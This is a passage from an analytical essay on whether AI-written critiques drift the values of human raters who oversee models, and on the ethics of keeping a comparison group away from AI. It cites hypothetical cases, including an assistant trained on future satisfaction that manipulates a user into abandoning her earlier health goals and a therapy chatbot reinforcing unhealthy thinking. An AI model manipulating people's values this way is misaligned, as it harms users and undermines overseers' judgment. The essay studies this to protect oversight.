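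*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also requires that the influence deliberately subvert honesty, transparency and autonomy. Reading four hundred critiques that sincerely argue for the same conclusion could wear down the rater's resistance to it, but the critiques may not be manipulative by this definition because nobody designed them to change her mind.

Sharma and colleagues ask whether a person's judgment is authentic, meaning true to her own values, regardless of intent. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. She may know that the forest matters ecologically, but a conversation with an AI could pressure her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs first. Her judgment would then be inauthentic even though her facts were right. This standard is hard to apply because a researcher usually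 can't observe a person's own values.

The company's logs are easier to check. Suppose the rater read 400 critiques about comforting lies. If 380 of them defended such lies, several cited studies that don't exist, and the software gave her no way to dispute the critiques, the company would have good reason to distrust her new score. It would have much less reason if the critiques had been accurate and balanced.

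The strongest objection to judging a change by its history is that people can reach a correct opinion in a bad way. The potter Josiah Wedgwood produced a medallion of a kneeling man in chains for the abolitionists, and women wore it in bracelets and hairpins. Some people presumably turned against the slave trade because their friends had, and they were right to oppose it. The researcher who told the jazz stories accepts a similar drawback in their own standard, which would forbid pressing a magic button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people somehow kept control over the change. So if the company finds that its critiques were one-sided, it should trust the 58 less, but it has not learned that 53 is right.

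### Whether the person endorses the change

The company could also show the rater what it found, including the 380 critiques on one side, and ask whether she stands by her new opinion. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) includes a related requirement, called reflective endorsement, that a person looking back with her final preferences should not wish things had gone differently in some readily available way.

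A corrupted person may endorse the corruption. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health instead. Alice ends up truly satisfied with her unhealthy diet, although her earlier self would have been horrified. Carroll and colleagues warn that trusting only a person's final verdict gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people.

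Asking the earlier self instead doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences at the start and keeps serving them. If the patient at first endorses unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot may encourage them even though he would later have come to question them. The islanders' opinion of the slave trade would have the same kind of authority as that patient's first preferences.

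Philosophers have discussed this mostly in relation to large personal decisions. *Choosing for changing selves I* examines which values people should use when deciding whether to adopt a child or emigrate, since doing so may change what they value. L. A. Paul argues that such transformative experiences are a problem for the standard theory of rational choice, because under that theory people should choose by their present values. Agnes Callard thinks that people can rationally work towards values they only partly understand, as the first jazz listener does. A rater who suspected that she knew too little about grief and asked to spend a week with dementia nurses would be doing something similar, because she would have her own reason for the change before it happened.

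Endorsement is still useful as a one-sided test. If the rater learns how selective the critiques were and says she would never have accepted the lie had she known, the company has strong evidence that something went wrong. If she still defends the lie, the company learns much less. Even a retraction needs careful interpretation, because people who have just heard that a machine influenced them may overcorrect out of embarrassment.

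### Whether the change survives new information

A third approach is to give the exposed judges the best case against their new opinion, written by people. It might include accounts of residents who stopped trusting the staff after discovering their lies. If the judges' average then fell from 58 to 54, much of their change of opinion had probably depended on hearing only one side.

Teng and colleagues described the internalization of moral values from AI as alarming, but a lasting change isn't necessarily corruption. People can remember a good reason for two weeks as well as a bad one, so waiting to see whether a change lasts isn't enough to tell corruption from learning.

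Dogma survives counterarguments too, so a view that survives them is not necessarily well founded. A committed conspiracy theorist may treat all contrary evidence as part of the plot. If the critiques had taught the raters to dismiss objections to comforting lies as naive, their scores might not change, and the company could mistake stubbornness for well-founded belief. Conversely, someone who has learned well should change her mind when the new facts are good enough, so a fall in the scores does not always indicate corruption.

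The three approaches therefore work better together. One-sided critiques, raters who withdraw their opinions once informed, and scores that do not hold up against counterarguments would together make a strong case for corruption. Accurate critiques, informed endorsement and stable scores would remove the most obvious reasons for doubt, but would not prove that the raters had learned something true.

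### Corruption by whose standard?

Roger Dearnaley, discussing how well-meaning AI might accidentally corrupt people's values, remarked that "one ethical system's corruption is another ethical system's improvement". Someone who values honesty most will call the move from 53 to 58 a decline, while someone who values comfort most may call it progress. A sceptic might conclude that measuring drift is pointless because there is no neutral person to interpret the result.

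To avoid taking sides, Carroll and colleagues propose allowing an AI's influence only if every possible version of the person considers the result at least as good as having no AI. In Bob's case, this rule only permits leaving him alone. Kanwal and Tran object that such a strict rule would often recommend doing nothing in real situations too. It would have stopped the abolitionists, since many people wanted the slave trade to continue.

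But the sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow from Dearnaley's remark. The person who puts honesty first and the person who puts comfort first can agree that the raters moved by 5 points and that the critiques caused it, and both can use that knowledge. They can also agree on some faults, such as raters changing their minds because of an invented medical study. If nobody measures the drift, the company will train its next model on the new ratings anyway, and so accept the change without anyone deciding to.

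The remark also applies mainly to disagreements that remain once people have the same facts. Some of the gap may exist because the exposed judges know things that the unexposed judges don't, and the company can check for that.

### Briefing the unexposed judges

After the October test, the company could have people list every factual claim about dementia in the critiques, check each one against medical sources, and discard those that are false. They would write the rest up in two pages, without recommending anything or using AI. Both groups would read the pages and score the answers again a week later. Nobody appears to have tried this with overseers, and the results below are invented:

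| When | Exposed judges | Unexposed judges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the briefing | 58 | 53 | 5 |
| After the briefing | 58 | 56 | 2 |

The gap has fallen by 3 points. This suggests that much of the original difference came from information, and that the unexposed judges had been stricter partly because they didn't know, for example, how quickly many residents forget a painful answer. Facts could plausibly have this effect. Kanwal and Tran report from their earlier research that students' educational preferences sometimes rested on mistaken beliefs and changed when someone corrected those beliefs.

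The 3 points could still reflect corruption if the critiques presented the facts selectively. Even if every statement in the briefing was true, the critiques might have mentioned how quickly residents forget but left out how some of them react when they catch a nurse lying. The briefers would then have passed the AI's selection on to the unexposed judges, and the gap would have shrunk because both groups had heard the same one-sided account. To test this, different people could look for relevant facts that the critiques omitted and brief everybody again. If both groups then dropped to about 52, the first briefing had moved the unexposed judges mainly by omitting those facts.

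False claims need a separate check, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that they persuade people about as well as accurate ones. The company could tell the exposed judges which of the claims they had read were false. If the judges' average score then fell from 58 to 55, false claims had accounted for those 3 points, and the company would have good reason not to train on the earlier scores.

The 2 points left after the first briefing look more suspicious. The unexposed judges now have the same checked facts, so repetition or a persuasive style may explain the rest. But the exposed judges have also spent ten months reading detailed discussions of individual cases, and some of what they learned may not fit into two pages. An experienced nurse, for example, often can't explain how she knows that a patient is about to panic. The critiques also contain arguments, and a good argument can change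 a careful person's mind without giving her any new information. Finally, reading a briefing once is unlikely to have as much effect as reading the same facts every week.

The rise from 53 to 56 could also have come from chance or from taking the test again. To check, the company should give a random half of the unexposed judges a briefing on an unrelated subject. With a standard deviation of 15 points, it would need about 390 judges in each half to detect a 3-point effect reliably. Like the supervised session with a companion, the briefing should come at the end of the study, because it exposes the judges to material that an AI selected.

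### What a gap justifies

An unexplained gap justifies an inquiry. The company can find the questions where the gap is largest, read the critiques on those questions, and run the checks above. A gap spread evenly over fifty questions might have an ordinary explanation, such as exposed judges becoming more generous with every score. If the gap appeared only on comforting lies, the company could focus on a few hundred critiques.

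The gap may also justify a pause in using the exposed judges' ratings of comforting lies to train new models until the inquiry ends. The company could keep using their ratings of everything else. This would prevent a possible error from spreading into the next model and the critiques it writes. But the current assistant would keep answering widows during the pause, and its answers may be wrong. A pause makes most sense when the gap is large, the subject is serious and the training would be hard to undo.

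The company can also get a second opinion from dementia nurses, residents' families and people in the early stages of the disease, because they know what a comforting lie does to the person who hears it. Many of them will use chatbots, so they can't replace the unexposed judges as a comparison group. They should see the strongest case from each group of judges without knowing which group made it, so that they don't favour the unexposed judges just for avoiding AI.

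The company should not automatically return to 53. Kanwal and Tran would limit how far and how fast an AI may move people's preferences from a baseline, and the gap is a rough measure of that distance. Yet they concede that a baseline without intervention is not enough where existing preferences include serious harms such as discrimination. Carroll and colleagues similarly object to judging an AI by the preferences people would have developed without it, because doing so gives up the chance for the AI to help anyone improve on those preferences. An automatic return would also give the final say to the unexposed judges, whom the company chose for comparison and not for their wisdom.

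A manager who sees the result before deciding how to respond will be tempted to choose the most convenient explanation. The company should therefore decide before October how large a gap will trigger an inquiry, who will conduct it, and which ratings it will hold back in the meantime. It should not decide in advance which group is right.

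## The ethics of keeping people from AI

The company's October results depend on a few hundred people accepting a burden, and some of them have lived without AI since January. The knowledge mostly benefits others, such as the company and the people who will use its models. Under the rules of research ethics for such requests, the company can easily justify keeping AI off a judge's work screen, but keeping it out of the rest of her life is much harder to justify.

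### What a judge gives up

A judge who works without critiques may be slower and therefore earn less. Cui and colleagues estimated that a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. If critiques helped raters as much and the company paid per answer, a judge without them would earn about a fifth less than colleagues who have them. Equal hourly wages would fix that, but she would still lack experience that her next employer may want.

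A holdout member who is also barred from using AI at home loses other things. She can't ask a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit, and a lawyer would charge more than the deposit is worth. If she takes an evening course in statistics, she will have no one to explain a problem to her late at night. She also misses some of what her friends talk about. She may gain something in return, since Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely.

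AI-assisted medical care is the most serious loss. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support detected 29% more cancers than standard screening. A ban that kept a judge from such a scan could endanger her life.

These losses can grow even if the terms of the ban never change. Someone without a smartphone missed little in 2008 but may struggle to pay for parking today. Similarly, a judge can give up AI fairly easily while her bank still takes phone calls. If the bank closes its phone line because nearly all its customers use an AI assistant, she has to ask for an exemption or leave the study. Members of the unexposed group therefore lose more as AI use spreads, while spillover makes the group less useful to the company.

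### When experts honestly disagree

Doctors who run trials also have to justify giving some people less than others. The usual requirement is equipoise, or uncertainty about which treatment is better. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Freedman (1987) distinguished two versions. Theoretical equipoise exists when the evidence for both treatments is exactly balanced. Freedman thought this was too fragile, because a hunch or the results from the first two patients can upset it, and researchers seldom start a trial without suspecting that the new treatment is better. Clinical equipoise exists when the expert community honestly disagrees, even if each expert has a firm opinion.

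The question of whether AI critiques distort raters' values meets Freedman's weaker standard, because some researchers expect AI to corrupt people's judgment, others expect people to cope, and the short experiments can't settle it. A manager who personally believes the critiques are harmless could still run the study in good conscience. But few experts would doubt that a judge should have access to software that finds more cancers. A ban on all AI covers both the uncertain case and the clear one. Freedman says researchers should redesign a trial to exclude an arm known to be inferior, which here means exempting health care from the ban.

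Freedman also requires that a successful trial be convincing enough to settle the dispute, which may be harder for the company to achieve. If it could keep only 40 judges unexposed, it would be asking them to give up AI for ten months for a study with about an even chance of detecting a 5-point gap. On Freedman's view, that study would be unethical as well as weak. He makes a similar complaint about "fastidious" trials, which control conditions so tightly that the results don't apply to ordinary practice. A study of judges in an isolated country house would have this fault.

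Some bioethicists reject equipoise because it treats researchers as the participants' doctors. The company isn't its raters' doctor, so equipoise is at most a useful analogy for overseers. But the duty not to expose people to serious harm doesn't depend on a doctor-patient relationship.

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, offers a more practical test. Its 2024 version generally requires researchers to compare a new treatment with the best proven one. They may withhold the proven treatment only for compelling scientific reasons, and only if going without it adds no risk of serious or irreversible harm. The code doesn't govern a study of raters, but the company can apply the same limit. It could withhold help with cover letters for ten months, but not help that might catch a tumour. Legal help should sometimes be exempt too, because a rater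 who loses her home or custody of her child may not be able to get it back.

Most medical exemptions would barely affect the baseline, since software that marks a spot on a scan doesn't expose patients to views on moral questions, such as whether comforting lies are acceptable. A therapy chatbot may also be health care, but a patient can spend hours talking with it about how people ought to treat each other. If a judge needs one, the company should let her use it, record the exposure, and keep counting her in her original group.

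### Consent to an unknown future

A judge who promises to avoid AI for five years can't know what she will be giving up in the fourth year, because nobody has built it yet. A patient who joins a drug trial at least knows which drug she might miss, though she may not know the side effects. The company could ask judges for a year at most and seek fresh consent for each further year. Consent would mean little if it depended on keeping judges ignorant. Before each renewal, somebody outside the company should therefore tell them what AI has begun to offer since they joined, even though some will leave when they hear it.

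Raters also depend on the company for their income, so a rater may worry that she will lose shifts if she refuses her manager. Someone other than her manager should therefore ask her. The company should also promise in writing that she can return to ordinary work with critiques.

Honesty about the uncertainty may make recruitment harder. *Study design factors influencing patients' willingness to participate in clinical research* found that patients were less willing to join a hypothetical study when its description expressed uncertainty about which option was better. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website about trials in ordinary medical care, suggests telling patients that nobody knows which is better and asking, "Would you be willing to help us find out?" Asking a judge this way treats her as a partner, but the company still has to tell her what she will lose.

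The company could also assign raters at random before asking for consent, then ask only those chosen to go without AI, while everyone else works as usual. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* reports a survey in which 75.4% of participants recommended that an ethics board approve a medical trial of this type, and 4.2% would definitely not have recommended it. The study wouldn't lose AI enthusiasts from the exposed group, because they would never be asked whether they would give AI up. But to keep the groups comparable, the company must still count raters who refuse the ban as members of the unexposed group. If half refuse and keep using AI critiques, the study needs four times as many raters, or about 564 per group instead of 141.

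### Leaving before October

The Declaration of Helsinki lets participants withdraw at any time without reprisal. This protects judges whose circumstances change, but it can leave the company with a self-selected group. A company could reduce departures by holding back most of a judge's pay until October, but judges who can't afford to lose that money wouldn't really be free to leave.

The company can ease the conflict by separating the ban from the study, so that a judge who goes back to AI can still take the October test and have her score counted in her original group. If a fifth of the unexposed judges went back at the start and everybody took the test, the company would need about 220 judges per group instead of 141. Recruiting more judges can't make up for missing scores, because a larger study with the same share of scores missing can be just as biased. Some scores will be missing anyway,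 because judges must be free to refuse the test.

### The experiment without a comparison group

The strongest argument for a holdout is that giving AI to everyone is also an experiment, and a badly run one. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and companies can change the model for all of them at once, often without a comparison group or a plan for stopping if people's values shift. Nobody asked the dementia raters to consent to a possible change in their values when critiques appeared on their screens. If the critiques corrupt judgment, giving them to all the raters affects twice as many people as giving them to half, and the company may never find out. Anyone who objects that the unexposed half is being deprived is assuming that the critiques are good for raters, which is part of what the study is meant to test.

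People nevertheless often object more to an experiment comparing two policies than to adopting either one untested. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one, each participant rated one of three decisions by a hospital director who wanted to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), printing the precautions on every doctor's badge scored 3.93, putting up posters in every room scored 4.35, and randomly assigning patients to one or the other scored 2.74.

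Across four of the studies, 18% of participants who read about an experiment complained about a lack of consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy applied to everyone, though none of the descriptions mentioned consent. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* reports a similar pattern in surveys of patients, who were more willing to receive an experimental treatment without consent outside a study than in a randomized trial, even though the trial would have had an ethical review.

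Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argued that people dislike particular policies, not experiments. An experiment can be less popular than either policy it tests because it includes both. If 30% of guests can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert or a peanut dessert is a problem for 30% of them, but randomly serving one or the other is a problem for 60%. When they re-analysed seven of the nine scenarios by comparing the experiment with whichever policy each person liked less, the experiments scored 3.48 on average and the less-liked policies an estimated 3.44. They also pointed out that, in the hospital scenario, only the experiment revealed that the director knew of two ways to save lives and was withholding one from each patient.

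In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. But opinions were split, with 44% ranking the experiment worst and 37% ranking it best. Health workers are also averse to experiments. In Vogt, Heck and colleagues' *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, between 28% and 57% of participants rated the experiment below both alternatives, depending on the scenario. Aversion was weakest for trials of COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because it was clear that experts didn't yet know which ones worked.

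Later attempts to reproduce the aversion had mixed results. Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports that a Danish-led team found the aversion when they repeated one of the original studies exactly, but not when they varied the scenarios. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) replies that the team changed too many things at once to show why the aversion had disappeared, and that it did appear on some of the team's measures. Some people clearly object to experiments as such, but how many depends heavily on the case and how researchers describe it.

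For overseers, both sides of this dispute suggest checking whether each arrangement would be acceptable if the company applied it to everyone. A company could reasonably have all its raters work without critiques, or give critiques to all of them if it had no good reason to think the critiques harmful. Randomly giving them to half therefore imposes nothing that would be wrong on its own. But forbidding all staff to use chatbots at home would intrude on their private lives, and limiting the ban to a random half wouldn't make it less intrusive. The argument about uncontrolled exposure therefore supports a holdout at work but can't justify a ban at home without real consent.

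Platforms largely avoid public objections to their A/B tests by keeping quiet about them. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that they don't ask users for consent and rarely tell them about the tests. The company can't keep a test secret from people who must cooperate with it at home.

The holdout also needs protection from managers who dislike its results. Meyer told Nautilus that without experiments, important decisions rest on the intuitions of whoever runs a company or hospital. Those leaders may not welcome the evidence. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* found that policymakers wanted fewer experiments after one showed that a popular programme didn't work, while public support for experiments stayed high. An independent board should therefore decide whether the holdout continues.

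### What happened to isolated juries

Courts have long isolated people to protect their judgment. According to the UNC School of Government, sequestered jurors typically stay together in a hotel for the whole trial, and guards keep the media away from them. In North Carolina, the judge decides whether to sequester a jury, and the state pays the expenses. The jurors in the 1995 murder trial of O. J. Simpson were sequestered for 265 days, nearly as long as the company's study.

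Sequestered jurors can come to resent their isolation. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that jurors in one trial secretly built a television antenna from a coat hanger to watch forbidden programmes. An unexposed judge who feels trapped can cheat more easily, because she only needs to borrow a phone.

Isolation can also make people less independent of each other. G. Thomas Munsterman, an expert on juries, told the newspaper that the Simpson jurors had in effect begun deliberating long before they were allowed to. Living together, they could sense each other's reactions to the evidence without discussing it. If the company housed its judges together, their opinions might also move together.

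Courts have also found that they often don't need to isolate jurors fully. New York required sequestration in all criminal cases, at a cost of about $4 million a year, until it abandoned the rule. Where a law has let deliberating jurors go home, the expected increase in mistrials did not occur. In the 2021 trial of the police officer Derek Chauvin, jurors slept at home during the testimony, and the court fully sequestered them only while they deliberated. The company could similarly reserve its strictest rules for the days before a test. This would reduce temporary influence, though it couldn't undo months of exposure.

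The precedent of jury sequestration gives the company only limited authority. Courts can compel jurors because a defendant's freedom may depend on the verdict, but the holdout judges decide nothing. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1994) objected to full sequestration even for juries, arguing that it was disrespectful and assumed jurors would disobey instructions. The piece noted that nobody suggests sequestering professional judges who decide cases alone.

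### Children

Overseers are adults, so the company has no direct need to study children. It would include children only if it recruited whole households or communities to reduce spillover. Those children would then have to go without AI to improve a measurement of someone else.

When people can't consent to research and are unlikely to benefit from it, the Declaration of Helsinki allows them to be included only if the research aims to help the group they belong to, can't be done with people who can consent, and carries minimal risk and burden. Keeping children from AI to improve a study of adult raters would fail these conditions.

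Leaving children out of holdout groups is a serious scientific loss, because only people who grow up without AI can show how it affects values that form in childhood. An adult's ten months without chatbots can't replace that evidence. But a child who spends her school years without tools that her classmates use can't repeat them, and she may find as an adult that some careers are harder to enter. When the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after eighth grade in 1972, Justice William Douglas objected that the court hadn't heard from two of the three teenagers concerned.

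Many parents keep their children from chatbots for their own reasons. Researchers could study those families if parents and children both agree, but shouldn't pay parents to impose the restriction. The company should let judges' children use AI as they normally would, even though a judge may then hear a chatbot's opinions from her child.

### Choosing an arrangement

The company can accept a weaker baseline in return for a lighter burden, but a heavier burden doesn't always buy a better one:

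| Arrangement | What people give up | Cost to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No critiques at work, AI allowed at home | Some speed and experience with AI tools | The gap covers only the critiques, and more AI influence arrives from home |
| No AI at work or at home for up to a year, with pay, exemptions and free exit | Convenience, some advice and part of a shared culture | Volunteers may be unusual, some AI gets through, and slow drift may not appear in time |
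| People who already abstain | Nothing they wanted | They may differ from raters in their values, and nobody assigned them at random |
| A whole community without AI | The same things, including for residents who object | Less influence arrives through conversation, but local fashions can look like effects of AI |
| A guarded house | Family life, privacy and ordinary work | The gap reflects isolation as well as AI, and residents influence each other |

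The first arrangement is the easiest for most companies to defend. It resembles how people worked until recently, doesn't restrict raters' private lives, and lets a company assign its raters at random. It answers a narrow question, but the company can act on the answer by withdrawing or changing its critiques.

A ban that extends to the home is defensible for adult volunteers if they can leave freely and keep access to medical care and urgent legal help. They should be paid for the inconvenience. At the weekly rate that Zhao and colleagues offered, ten months without AI would cost about $1,700 per judge, or nearly $350,000 for 200 judges. A long ban would probably need a higher rate. But very high pay would attract people who badly need money, and losing free advice may also hurt them most. The company could offer part of the payment as help from a human tutor or lawyer, to replace some of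 what the judge gave up. Those professionals may use AI themselves, so the company would have to pay for ones who don't, or accept some indirect exposure to AI.

Studying people who already abstain from AI doesn't require anyone to give anything up. They could still be useful for trying out test questions or measuring how much AI reaches people who avoid it. A community that has chosen to restrict technology can agree to be studied on similar terms. Creating such a community for research is much harder to justify, because a majority can't consent for a resident who relies on AI to translate her doctor's instructions. Guarded isolation has the worst balance of harm to benefit, since it deprives people of the most and still gives the company a poor comparison.

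One-year terms are most limiting when the company is looking for slow drift. If 80% of its 200 unexposed judges renewed each year, only 82 would still be avoiding AI in the fifth year, and they would be the ones who least minded doing so. The company could instead start a new random group every year, but it could then measure only the effect of one more year of AI use, rather than five.
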